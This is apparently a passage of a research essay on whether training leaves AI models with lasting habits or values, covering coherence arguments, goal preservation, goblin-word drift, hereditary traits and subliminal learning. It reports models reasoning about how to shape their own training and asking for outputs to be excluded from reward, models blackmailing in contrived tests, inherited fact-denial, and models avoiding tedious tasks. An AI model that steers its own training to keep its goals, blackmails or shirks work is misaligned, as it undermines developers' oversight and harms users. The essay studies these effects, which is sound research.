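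Marklund and colleagues trace the failure to a valuable end that the system can't reach often and a means that is easy to repeat but does little good by itself. Software projects often fit this description, since finishing a large program may take weeks but there is nearly always another byte of memory to save. The comparison is loose, because the theorem is about a system with a mistaken reward function that it maximises perfectly. A real model with a mild preference for saving memory and many other motives might only tidy its code a bit too much.

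### From scattered drives to a single score

The AI with 200 wants not only stores judgements but adds them all up. In a footnote to *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect this because any method that trains an AI to use scarce resources efficiently tends to make its preferences consistent enough to combine into a score. This is one of a family of "coherence arguments" for the claim that capable agents will act as if they maximised a single quantity, because agents that don't will waste things they want.

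Suppose a model writes a program with two parts, and training rewards both speed and low memory use. In the first part, the model adds 10 seconds of running time to save 1 megabyte. In the second, it won't add 1 second to save 10 megabytes. Reversing both choices would make the program 9 seconds faster and save 9 megabytes, so any grader that rewards speed and low memory use would score it higher. Training should therefore push the model to trade time for memory at the same rate throughout the program, and a collection of independent habits would be unlikely to do that.

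The pressure toward consistency is real, but it mostly makes the model consistent about means. An accountant can keep consistent books without loving money. Similarly, a model can trade running time against memory use at a steady rate because the grader scores them that way. The argument doesn't show that the model would still care about that rate once the grader is gone.

Training also corrects only the inconsistencies that lower a model's score. A model might write programs that use little memory for coding contests and web pages that use a lot. This looks inconsistent, but it doesn't lower the score if only the contests limit memory, and an efficient agent that cared only about passing tests would do the same. Efficiency can therefore support habits tied to particular contexts as easily as a general preference for thrift.

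Another worry is that coherence is too easy to satisfy, because any behaviour maximises some score if the score can award a point for doing whatever the habits dictate. In a discussion beneath *Value systematization*, one commenter argued that a moral rule such as "don't kill" can be rewritten mathematically as a utility function, so that someone with many rules is really maximising a sum. Ngo called this a straightforwardly incorrect account of people who live by rules, since their whole point is to reject that way of deciding, and their rules often give conflicting answers. The rewriting may be mathematically possible, but it doesn't help predict what such people will do in a new case. A coherence argument is informative only if it limits what the score can depend on, for instance to outcomes in the world, and the argument from efficiency doesn't supply that limit.

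Hägele and colleagues object on different grounds. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step according to a rule, and almost none of the possible dynamical systems optimise for a fixed goal. They infer that developers won't get an optimiser without considerable effort. But this argument relies on counting possibilities, as does the argument that AI values will be alien because few possible values are human. Developers are also already making a considerable effort to produce models that reliably complete tasks.

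A single score might also make some leftover values disappear. The same commenter on Ngo's essay points out that if one value always loses to the others, an agent can delete it and act exactly as before, with less to compute. An agent could delete a preference for low memory use this way if correctness always overruled it and the preference never decided anything else, but not if the preference broke ties between equally correct programs.

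### Curiosity, titanium cubes and reflection

A sufficiently capable AI could examine its own drives and decide which to keep. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably have no use for curiosity, because it could calculate the value of information instead. This is decision theorists' term for how much better an agent expects to do if it can find something out before choosing.

Suppose an AI can use a familiar routine that passes its tests with probability 0.80, or a new one. There is a 30 percent chance that the new routine is good and passes with probability 0.95, and a 70 percent chance that it is poor and passes with probability 0.60. Without a trial, the new routine has a 0.705 chance of passing, so the AI should use the familiar one. If a trial first shows which kind the new routine is, the AI can use it when it is good and the familiar one otherwise, which gives a 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7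 × 0.80 = 0.845 chance of passing. That is 0.045 higher than with the familiar routine alone, so the AI should run the trial if doing so lowers its chance of passing by less than 0.045, even if it takes no pleasure in learning the answer.

One objection is that curiosity can lead to benefits nobody could have calculated, as when someone pokes at a discoloured patch of ground and finds buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people already sense which oddities deserve a look. A strange squawk from the bathroom gets immediate attention, a discoloured patch gets a little, and finding your hand still attached to your wrist each morning gets none. An AI could learn from past cases how often each kind of oddity mattered, and set aside time accordingly. It could treat novelty the same way, trying many options while it still had something to learn and then settling on the best. If it wanted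 only tasty cheesecake, it might use up a galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then eat the best one forever without getting bored.

Their example of an AI whose only desire is to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes shows why the same AI wouldn't calculate away its taste for symmetry. Someone suggests that the cube-making AI change itself to want happiness. It correctly predicts that it would be happy afterwards and would never want to change back. But it also predicts that there would be fewer cubes, and since cubes are all it cares about now, it declines. For much the same reason, people would turn down a pill that made them obsessed with titanium cubes.

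An agent judges a change to its values by the values it has at the time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them. It has no such reason to protect its subgoals, which it will routinely revise as it learns more.

Yudkowsky and Soares are consistent, provided that the AI's score counts symmetry but not curiosity. If the AI explores only because exploring helps it produce symmetrical things, a better method of exploring would get it more symmetry, and it should switch. But it doesn't want symmetry as a means to anything else, so no calculation could replace symmetry with a better means. The other 199 wants don't give the AI a reason to drop symmetry either. If it already divides its resources to get the highest total score, taking resources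 away from symmetry would lower that total.

This becomes strained with the taste for elegant memory use, because that taste has much the same history as a curiosity drive. Both began as useful instincts, and the AI needs neither once it can calculate when exploring or saving memory is useful. Yet the AI in the cube example keeps its taste for elegant memory use as a final value, while the same chapter suggests that an AI might well replace its curiosity. The example doesn't show which instincts an AI would keep, because the cube-maker's final values are already settled when the story begins. Yudkowsky and Soares do allow that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their final values, as humans did. But that could happen to curiosity as easily as to saving memory, and an AI that valued exploring for its own sake would refuse to replace its curiosity for the same reason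 that the cube-maker refuses happiness.

They need to explain how some instincts become part of the score while others remain mere tools. The distinction between stored actions and stored evaluations suggests that an instinct would be part of the score if planning uses it as a standard, and a tool if it only triggers behaviour. On that account, a taste for low memory use is at least a plausible candidate for the score, since a planner can easily compare memory use across programs.

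Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might change even its final goals. It might want others to be able to trust it, or have a goal about what kind of agent to be. It might also drop part of its goals because that part takes more resources to store than it is worth, since the situations in which it matters almost never arise. An AI that preferred to use little memory would have an extra reason to make such cuts, and it might cut a preference for symmetry that it rarely needed.

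All of this assumes an agent that already has a score. A model with only habits would have no settled standard for judging them, so the cube argument gives it no reason to keep or drop any of them. If it reflected on its habits, its decision would depend on which ones happened to be active at the time.

### Making values simpler

Reflection might also lead to what Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent learns to treat its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. Scientists do this with beliefs, as when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of Einstein's theory of relativity. Utilitarians do it with morality. Someone who begins by valuing honesty for its own sake may come to care mainly about welfare and start lying whenever that promotes it. Honesty has then changed from an end into a means, the reverse of what happened to thrift.

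In this process, pressure towards simplicity favours fewer and broader values, while what Ngo calls conservatism favours keeping the existing ones. An AI that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might reduce all three to the single goal of gaining power over the world. Ngo considers this the most plausible way for AIs to acquire broad and dangerous goals, though he agrees that it is very speculative.

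In the memory example, systematization would probably replace the odd preference with a broader one. Suppose a model has separate leanings towards low memory use, short programs, few tool calls and quick answers. The simplest value that covers them is something like "waste nothing", which is close to what the fictional AI Sable picks up. A model with that value would save memory when memory was scarce, but would use more memory to save something scarcer.

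Ngo also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which a broad value narrows. An AI that wants resources in general may end up wanting just money if its later training takes place only in settings where money is the sole resource, because the narrower value earns the same reward and may be simpler. Similarly, a model with a general preference for economizing could come to care specifically about saving memory if memory was the only limited resource in its later training tasks.

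Commenters on the essay question why an agent would ever systematize its values. If you value X, Y and Z, discovering that a simpler W roughly generates all three gives you no reason to care about W instead. You might use W as a shortcut and check now and then that you were still getting X, Y and Z. One commenter imagines somebody who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute, and who would still want that after learning what the gear does in the larger machine.

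Ngo answers that many values are too poorly defined to be left as they are. Two moral rules may conflict, or it may be unclear what counts as lying, and a broader value settles such cases. This is persuasive for honesty, and perhaps also for "elegant memory use". An AI that cared about that would have to decide whether it means the highest amount a program uses at once or the total over time, and whether to count disk space and the memory that the AI itself occupies. Its decisions could make the taste very different from anything in its training.

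People don't organise most of their tastes into a system. Ngo notes that hardly anyone feels an urge to do this with their taste in food, and he expects AIs to systematize their values less than humans do because they have more room to store complicated ones. He also doubts that an AI would simplify its values so far that it ends up with a goal like tiny molecular squiggles, because its earlier self would find that goal alien and resist the change. A minor preference about code might be more like a taste for olives than a moral principle, and survive reflection mainly because nobody examined it.

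### A model that considers its own training

Reflection of roughly this kind has begun to appear in real models. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models. The model considered, for example, that a bad action now might be reinforced and so become more likely in future. Sometimes it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in later situations and took this into account in deciding what to do. The researchers, who work at Apollo Research, noticed this reasoning while reading transcripts from routine tests. They hadn't tried to provoke it, and the tests where it appeared didn't mention training or future models.

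OpenAI reports similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, but at other times it reasoned about this and went ahead anyway. It also wrote requests for some of its outputs to be left out of training or given a negative reward. In other cases it inferred what training had rewarded from its own behaviour.

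Such reasoning is hard to explain on the strictest version of the habits-only view. A model that reasons about which of its tendencies should last is evaluating them, which a set of reflexes would not need to do. A sceptic could reply that this reasoning is itself a learned pattern. It was only occasional, and Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it developed during reinforcement learning out of reward-seeking and elaborate thinking about how tests and training work. Models could also have picked it up from human text, which is full of people asking themselves what kind of person they want to be.

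If the pattern became common, though, it would give leftover preferences a new way to survive. A model that preferred programs that use little memory, and suspected it was in training, could write such programs in order to keep that preference. High scores for those programs would then strengthen it. The habit of inferring what training rewarded could also turn a mere tendency into a final value. A model might notice that it always saves memory, conclude that this must be its purpose, and begin to plan around it.

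Nobody has reported a model protecting an odd taste in this way. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could preserve goals the developers don't want. They urge companies to look for such reasoning throughout training, because testing only the finished model could be too late.

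## Whether a habit outlasts the training that rewarded it

Most habits would have to last without reasoning like GLM-5.3's to help preserve them. Consider a model that has learned to save memory under a tight limit and then goes through further training that isn't meant to keep or remove the habit. Whether the habit lasts depends first on how much it lowers the model's reward in the later training, and a model with a single parameter can show why.

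### The arithmetic of one habit

Suppose a model writes a frugal program with probability p and a lavish one otherwise, and that one parameter θ sets p through the logistic function,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

When θ is 0, half the programs are frugal, and when it is 2.94, 95 percent are. After each attempt, reinforcement learning changes θ in proportion to the reward. A frugal attempt raises θ by (1 − p) times its reward, and a lavish one lowers it by p times its reward. Frugal attempts turn up with probability p and lavish ones with probability 1 − p, so the expected change per step is

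change in θ = learning rate × p(1 − p) × A,

where A is the habit's reward advantage, the average reward of frugal programs minus that of lavish ones.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two kinds of program are equally common and 0.0475 when 95 percent are frugal. Training measures a habit's effect on reward by comparing attempts with and without it, and a model that nearly always does the same thing produces few such comparisons. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) derives a formula for any number of options, in which updates shrink as the model becomes more confident in the option it chose.

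To find how long a change takes, let o be the odds of the habit, p / (1 − p). With a learning rate of 1 and small steps, moving the odds from o₁ to o₂ takes

steps = (F(o₂) − F(o₁)) / A, where F(o) = o − 1/o + 2 ln o.

A habit that appears 95 percent of the time has odds of 19, which makes F about 24.8. At 5 percent, F is about −24.8. Going from 5 to 95 percent therefore raises F by about 49.7, which takes 49.7 / 0.1, or about 500 steps, when the advantage is 0.1.

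| Effect of the habit on reward | Change in the habit | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 0.1 | Rises from 5% to 95% | About 500 |
| None | Stays at 95% | Any number |
| Costs 0.01 | Falls from 95% to 50% | About 2,500 |
| Costs 0.01 | Falls from 99% to 50% | About 10,800 |
| Costs 0.1 | Falls from 95% to 50% | About 250 |

A habit that lowers the score by a hundredth of a point takes five times as long to fall halfway as it took to form. After the first 500 training steps of that decline, it has only fallen from 95 to about 94 percent, and a developer who stopped there would hardly notice a change.

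Real habits may fade faster. The equation that the Beam team fitted to an actual training run has no p(1 − p) factor. If the log-odds fell by 0.01 at every step, the habit's probability would fall from 95 to 50 percent in about 290 steps instead of 2,500.

### Where the idealisation breaks down

Habits in real models share parameters, so training on other things can strengthen or weaken a habit by accident. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes models that had learned various rules and had to decide when to abandon a rule for an alternative. In one run, the model never tried the alternative to one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching away from that rule rose by 93 percentage points, presumably because what it learned from the other rules carried over.

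The same experiments show that a habit is harder to train away when the alternative is rare. When the switch made up 1 in 23 of the decisions in the pretraining text, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned to make it. When it was much rarer, reinforcement learning made things worse by strengthening the models' old choice. The memory example shows why. Developers usually score attempts in groups. If a habit appears in 99 percent of attempts, about 85 percent of groups of 16 contain no attempt without it, so those groups can't show how much the habit lowers the score.

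Noise can also shift a habit that has no effect on reward. The habit stays the same on average across runs, but it drifts in any one run because some frugal programs happen to score well for unrelated reasons and others badly. If each step in the one-parameter model averages 100 attempts, and unrelated causes make the reward vary by 0.5, a habit that starts at 95 percent would typically end up between 92 and 97 percent after 2,500 steps. Larger learning rates and smaller batches increase this drift. Geodesic simulated runs that all began with an even split between two equally rewarded actions, and those with small batches and large steps ended with very different splits.

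Fine-tuned language models drift in much the same way. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers fine-tuned models on data favouring no particular animal, the probability of naming each animal still shifted. Some probabilities rose, some fell, and some rose briefly before returning. Those that started higher moved more, as one would expect if fine-tuning shifts the log-odds of every animal by a similar amount, since the same shift moves a common answer by more percentage points than a rare one.

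Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that, for a simple mixture of behaviours, a habit can grow while the model is still learning its task even if it earns no more reward than its alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of a model's programs are frugal and correct, 10 percent are lavish and correct, and 60 percent fail. Correct programs earn 1 point, whether frugal or lavish, and failures earn none. Both kinds of correct program score above average, so training strengthens both, but the frugal kind appears three times as often at first, so training strengthens it more. By the time failures have dropped to 5 percent, about 87 percent of programs are frugal and correct and only 8 percent are lavish and correct.

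The choice of algorithm can add a similar bias. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared GRPO, which developers often use for language models, with the older and simpler REINFORCE on a simple choice problem. GRPO favoured options that were already likely, while REINFORCE did not.

Developers also use techniques that pull a model back towards an earlier or simpler state, such as weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If weight decay shrank θ by a thousandth per step, a habit that the model showed 95 percent of the time and that had no effect on reward would fall to about 81 percent in 700 steps. In a real network the effect is less predictable, because the habit's parameters also support skills that training keeps reinforcing.

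A penalty for departing from an earlier model does the opposite and can preserve a habit indefinitely. With a penalty of strength β, in the form developers commonly use, the habit settles where

log-odds = old log-odds + A / β.

If a habit appears 95 percent of the time and lowers reward by 0.01, then with β at 0.05 its log-odds fall by 0.2 and no further, so it settles at 94 percent however long training lasts. With β at 0.001, the habit would almost disappear.

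Finally, developers train models on the outputs of other models. If they trained each model on all of the previous one's outputs, the habit would on average stay as common as before. But developers select which outputs to use, and their selection can make the habit more common. Suppose they keep three quarters of the outputs that show the habit and half of those that don't. The odds that an output shows the habit would then be multiplied by 1.5 each round, so a habit found in 5 percent of outputs would reach 29 percent after five rounds and 75 percent after ten.

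### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of such a loop, in which the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to add them to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

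Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that most were in responses using one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The instructions for this personality, called "Nerdy", were to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

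The prompt explained part of this. To find the rest, OpenAI had Codex, its coding agent, compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward, which was meant only to encourage the Nerdy style, scored the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as goblins became more common under that prompt, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. The one-parameter model may explain why. Suppose the log-odds of a goblin are the sum of a shared parameter and a fixed amount for the context, and that goblins appear in 4 percent of Nerdy replies and 0.05 percent of others. Raising the shared parameter by 0.7 roughly doubles both rates. The AI would then have learned to mention goblins more in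 every context, with the prompt affecting only the starting rate.

How far a habit spreads can depend on small details of training. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, fine-tuned a small model on maths answers with the final result in a box, then asked it questions that weren't about maths. It boxed 10.3 percent of those answers. When each training answer also contained the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", it boxed 94.5 percent. A filler sentence that didn't mention boxes raised the figure to 62.5 percent, which the researchers can't explain. A model that writes out its reasoning while training under a memory limit might state a general policy of this kind, and so be frugal well beyond programming contests.

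In OpenAI's case, fine-tuning probably helped to spread the habit. Training rewarded playful replies, some of which contained goblins, and more goblins appeared in later outputs. OpenAI then used some of those outputs as examples for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

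OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction telling Codex not to mention goblins or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The fixes were incomplete, and TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) collects examples from a conversation about a presentation that May, including "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie".

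All this is good evidence that the models had a habit, but almost none that they valued goblins. The goblins turned up as figures of speech in replies about something else. OpenAI reports no case in which a model steered a conversation towards goblins, gave a worse answer to mention one, or looked for another way to bring them in after being told not to. The slips that TidBITS noticed aren't evidence of a desire either, since people can keep saying "um" after a warning without wanting to. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something closer to a goblin, but a single crude drawing could easily be a failed unicorn.

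The goblin case doesn't quite show a habit outlasting its training either. GPT-5.5 learned from examples full of goblins, so training was still pushing it towards them. Its training also began before OpenAI found the faulty reward, so that reward may have contributed too. The case does show that a habit created by one training pressure can be passed on through another. The reward created the habit under one prompt, and imitation could then carry it into a model that was never shipped with that prompt.

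### Traits that survive filtering

Filtering the training data is the obvious remedy, and a word search can find most of the examples that mention goblins. Other traits are harder to filter out. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examined three "hereditary traits" that Gemini models showed after supervised fine-tuning and some other models did not.

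One habit was negative emotion, which the researchers measured by repeatedly telling a model that it was wrong. Another was date confusion. When asked to summarise a document from 2026, Gemini often doubted that the year could be 2026. The third was blackmail, in a highly contrived test that gives a model the chance to use someone's secret against them.

To find where the traits came from, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data, varying only the source of the answers. When the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the fine-tuned model showed date confusion and a readiness to blackmail. It showed neither when trained on Olmo 3's original answers, which came from two other reasoning models. These two traits therefore came from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. Negative emotion depended less on which model wrote the answers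 and fell when the prompts changed.

They then looked for the answers responsible for each trait. For date confusion, these were the answers to 734 prompts where either model mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the answers to 540 prompts where either model took on a role. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo 3's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. It seems that when examples of a behaviour are missing, the student infers what to do from related behaviour in the remaining data, whereas a different answer teaches it to do something else.

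Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found the same pattern with openly available models. The teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails nearly every time in one version of the test, and the student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

| Fine-tuning data for the student | How often it blackmails |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts | 25.8% |
| The same, without the 844 role-play prompts | 26.2% |
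| The same, with another model's answers to those 844 | 8.7% |

A different student, a base model from the Qwen family, picked up no blackmail at all, so the transfer isn't automatic.

In Conmy's most surprising result, a small Llama model picked up censorship from training on a Qwen model's answers to ordinary prompts. The Qwen model denied about 44 percent of documented facts on topics sensitive to the Chinese government. Conmy removed the 4 of 20,000 training examples that touched on such topics, but the Llama model still went from denying 1 percent of the facts to denying about 35 percent. Adding 660 relevant questions with honest answers lowered that to about 5 percent.

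A supporter of the persona view might expect this, because a student trained to imitate Gemma's answers may come to identify itself as Gemma and adopt the rest of the character. Conmy tested a simple form of that idea on negative emotion by removing every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names. The student no longer identified itself as Gemma but expressed just as much negative emotion. Google DeepMind adds that Gemini's three traits behaved too differently to come from a single "Gemini-ness". Subtler persona explanations are still possible, and mild versions of a trait may also get past the filter for that trait.

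Blackmail seems to have been passed on with Gemini's readiness to play roles, so developers searching the data for blackmail would have been looking for the wrong thing. An odd value, such as a taste for lean code, could likewise be passed on through answers that contain no code. But these are recognisable traits, and in two of the three cases a few hundred replacement answers were enough to remove them.

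### Subliminal learning

One proposed explanation is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in experiments where, for example, the student trained on number sequences that the teacher generated. It occurred mainly when both models started from the same base model. Because they then share the same initial parameters, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers can change its parameters in the same direction as the teacher's own training did, and so pass on the trait.

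In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a trait can last through a chain of models. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that named the owl, often as a favourite animal, and had it continue random number sequences. They kept only outputs made of digits and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on these outputs, had it produce its own numbers, and repeated the process for ten generations.

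The researchers asked each model to choose an animal. The first teacher mentioned owls every time, its student 55.6 percent of the time, and the tenth-generation model 21.1 percent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 replies. After the first student, the rate fell by about a tenth of its value per generation on average. Nobody rewarded the trait in any of those generations, and no text passed between the models mentioned owls.

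No one has produced a purer example of a leftover trait, but the result depends on special conditions. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned with a method that adds a small set of new parameters, and other researchers have found that the effect disappears when training adjusts all of the model's parameters. Two of the three chains began with teachers that Vo and colleagues had chosen because more of their outputs passed the filter. In a further chain, the teacher mostly answered in words, which left little data, and the trait disappeared.

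Subliminal learning is also a poor explanation for Gemini's hereditary traits, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters, and Conmy's teachers and students came from different families. The students also showed weaker date confusion than their teachers but stronger blackmail, so the strength of the traits didn't simply follow the teacher. Subliminal learning may matter more when a company trains successive versions from one base model, since a small taste could then pass most easily from one version to the next.

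### What each stage leaves behind

If traits pass so readily through example answers, supervised fine-tuning should strongly influence a model's apparent values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked these values in four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models by asking them 550 questions on eleven contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, at intervals during training. Another model classified each answer's stance on the issue as supportive, opposed or neutral.

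Fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and in a direction that depended on the data. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with a ChatGPT model, 72 percent of the relevant examples were neutral. Training the smaller Llama model on it raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset in which 67 percent of the relevant examples were supportive, made its answers more supportive. The makers of both datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions.

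Preference tuning on popular datasets then changed little, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse answers in those datasets differed mostly in style and took nearly the same positions. In the arithmetic above, this means the opinions had a reward advantage close to zero. When the researchers built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, preference tuning could shift opinions strongly, by up to 53 points on immigration. An algorithm that penalizes moving away from the fine-tuned model still barely changed them, but weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

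The "values" in this study are opinions a model expresses when asked. The study doesn't show that a model would act on them, let alone that it holds them as final values. But the result extends to some behaviour. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared production versions of two Gemini models with versions that had only gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The production and fine-tuned versions scored much alike on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming tasks. The researchers had expected the scores to differ, and they warn against applying the finding to other companies' models.

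This seems to conflict with the growth of reward-seeking in o3 during reinforcement learning. Both can be true if the fine-tuning answers come from a teacher model that has already been through reinforcement learning. The successor would then pick up the effects of the teacher's rewards by imitating its answers, much as happened with the goblins, and anyone comparing the successor's training stages would attribute those effects to fine-tuning.

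Pretraining leaves traces too, and researchers had documented some of them before reasoning models existed. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued in *Embers of autoregression* that we should understand a language model by asking what problem it was trained to solve. Because that problem was predicting the next word, they expected models to do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They found that models did, for example reversing a list of words more accurately when the reversed list made a probable sentence.

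The latest follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested whether these embers remained in OpenAI's o1 after reinforcement learning. On a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, o1 decoded 92 percent of messages correctly when the hidden message was likely text and 47 percent when it was very unlikely. It also used more reasoning on unlikely answers. On other tasks, though, o1 had largely lost the earlier models' difficulty with rare variants, such as forming an acronym from the second letters of words. The difficulty reappeared only when the researchers made some of the tasks harder.

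Models have improved enormously since o1, so those scores are out of date, but the pattern is still instructive. Reinforcement learning weakened the bias toward probable text most where that bias had caused wrong answers, and left more of it where the task was hard. This bias affects what a model does well, though, and a model can be bad at unlikely text without having a preference against it. Some of the bias may not be left over from earlier training, since o1 still wrote its answers by choosing probable words.

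### When later training erases a habit

However, there is good evidence that later training can remove learned behaviour, sometimes very fast. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small networks learned from humans to respect certain constraints and then trained in a "sandbox" that rewarded only finishing the task. They broke the constraints less than 0.7 percent of the time before the sandbox and 99.9 percent of the time afterwards. The violation rate passed 99 percent within five encounters with each situation at every learning rate tested. Networks that kept rehearsing their earlier lessons during the sandbox stage broke the constraints at most 0.01 percent of the time.

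The networks are tiny, and the sandbox rewarded exactly the conduct they had learned to avoid. De la Fuente and Conmy found that further training also eroded a habit in a much larger model, even though it didn't reward the opposite conduct. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers written from a philosophy of impermanence, which made it less likely to misbehave out of self-interest in staged scenarios but lowered its score on hard science questions. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained it further on ordinary instructions, with answers from the original Qwen model, its science score recovered but it lost some of its good behaviour.

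Nothing in those instructions penalised the behaviour, so under the one-parameter model it should have stayed where it was. It shifted because the parameters are shared, and imitating the original model's answers pulled the whole system back towards the original model. Mixing the same kind of data in from the start preserved both the score and the behaviour. The behaviour also lasted better if the model had first trained on documents about the philosophy.

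By contrast, OpenAI's experiment with good traits found resistance to harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that trained habits can last. Jagadeesh and colleagues call that evidence preliminary. The amount of training may explain the difference. A little fine-tuning is easy to undo, while a long run of reinforcement learning may push a habit up to the flat end of the logistic curve, where the updates are small. Nobody has yet measured this for a trait with no moral content, such as using little memory.

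Erasing a habit also depends on whether later training reaches the contexts where the habit appears. Barzdukas and colleagues built a small model that answered multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions with one label and refused those with another, and "Bob" did the reverse. When they rewarded correct answers to questions with Alice's label, the model always became Alice, and its accuracy on Bob's questions fell from 40 percent to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Training selected the whole Alice character, including her refusals, because it never tested them.

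In another of their constructions, each question included a year. Training on questions from 2025 improved the model's answers for that year, but it still did badly on 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 didn't help with 2027. The researchers designed the model to behave like this, so the result shows only that such resistance to training is possible. Like the Tahoe squirrels' snake defences, a habit of saving memory in some rare kind of program could survive any amount of training on other kinds.

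A habit may also remain after it stops showing. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, a short text that had been present throughout training, their tenth-generation models never mentioned an owl. Yet on every test prompt, the models' internal activity was still shifted in the direction that owl training had produced in the first teachers. The researchers then took the difference in activity between a tenth-generation model and the original model, and added it to the original, again without the system prompt. The original model started naming owls, although the tenth-generation model did not under the same conditions.

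## Whether models already have preferences nobody trained

Researchers traced the goblins to a faulty reward and the owls to 90 training examples, but finished models also show tendencies that nobody has traced to a cause. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) looked for such tendencies in 20 models from 10 providers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

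Most earlier studies relied on stated preferences, asking a model which of two things it would prefer when its answer had no consequences. Wang and colleagues inferred revealed preferences from choices the model had to carry out. Each prompt offered two tasks, and the model wrote A or B on the first line, then started the task it had chosen. The researchers randomized the task order and corrected their scores for position, because many models tend to pick the first option, or the second, because of its position. In one experiment, the odds that Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks were 257 to 1.

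### Short lists and long lists

In the first experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, with the longer one always containing twice as many items. Three tasks were tedious: converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, alphabetizing words and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms (NASA as "Never Actually Starts Anything"). Most pairs ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160, and each model made 900 choices.

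Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, even where the creative task needed just as much text, so a preference for writing less can't explain the whole pattern. The difference was larger in more capable models. It correlated with a general index of capability at 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and at 0.58 among the nine that don't reason, though the second result could be chance with so few models. As capability rose, the models without reasoning mainly chose long tedious lists less often, while the reasoning models also chose long creative ones more often.

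Wang and colleagues find this surprising because people largely want AI systems to take over dull work, and the companies that sell these systems have strong reason to train them for it.

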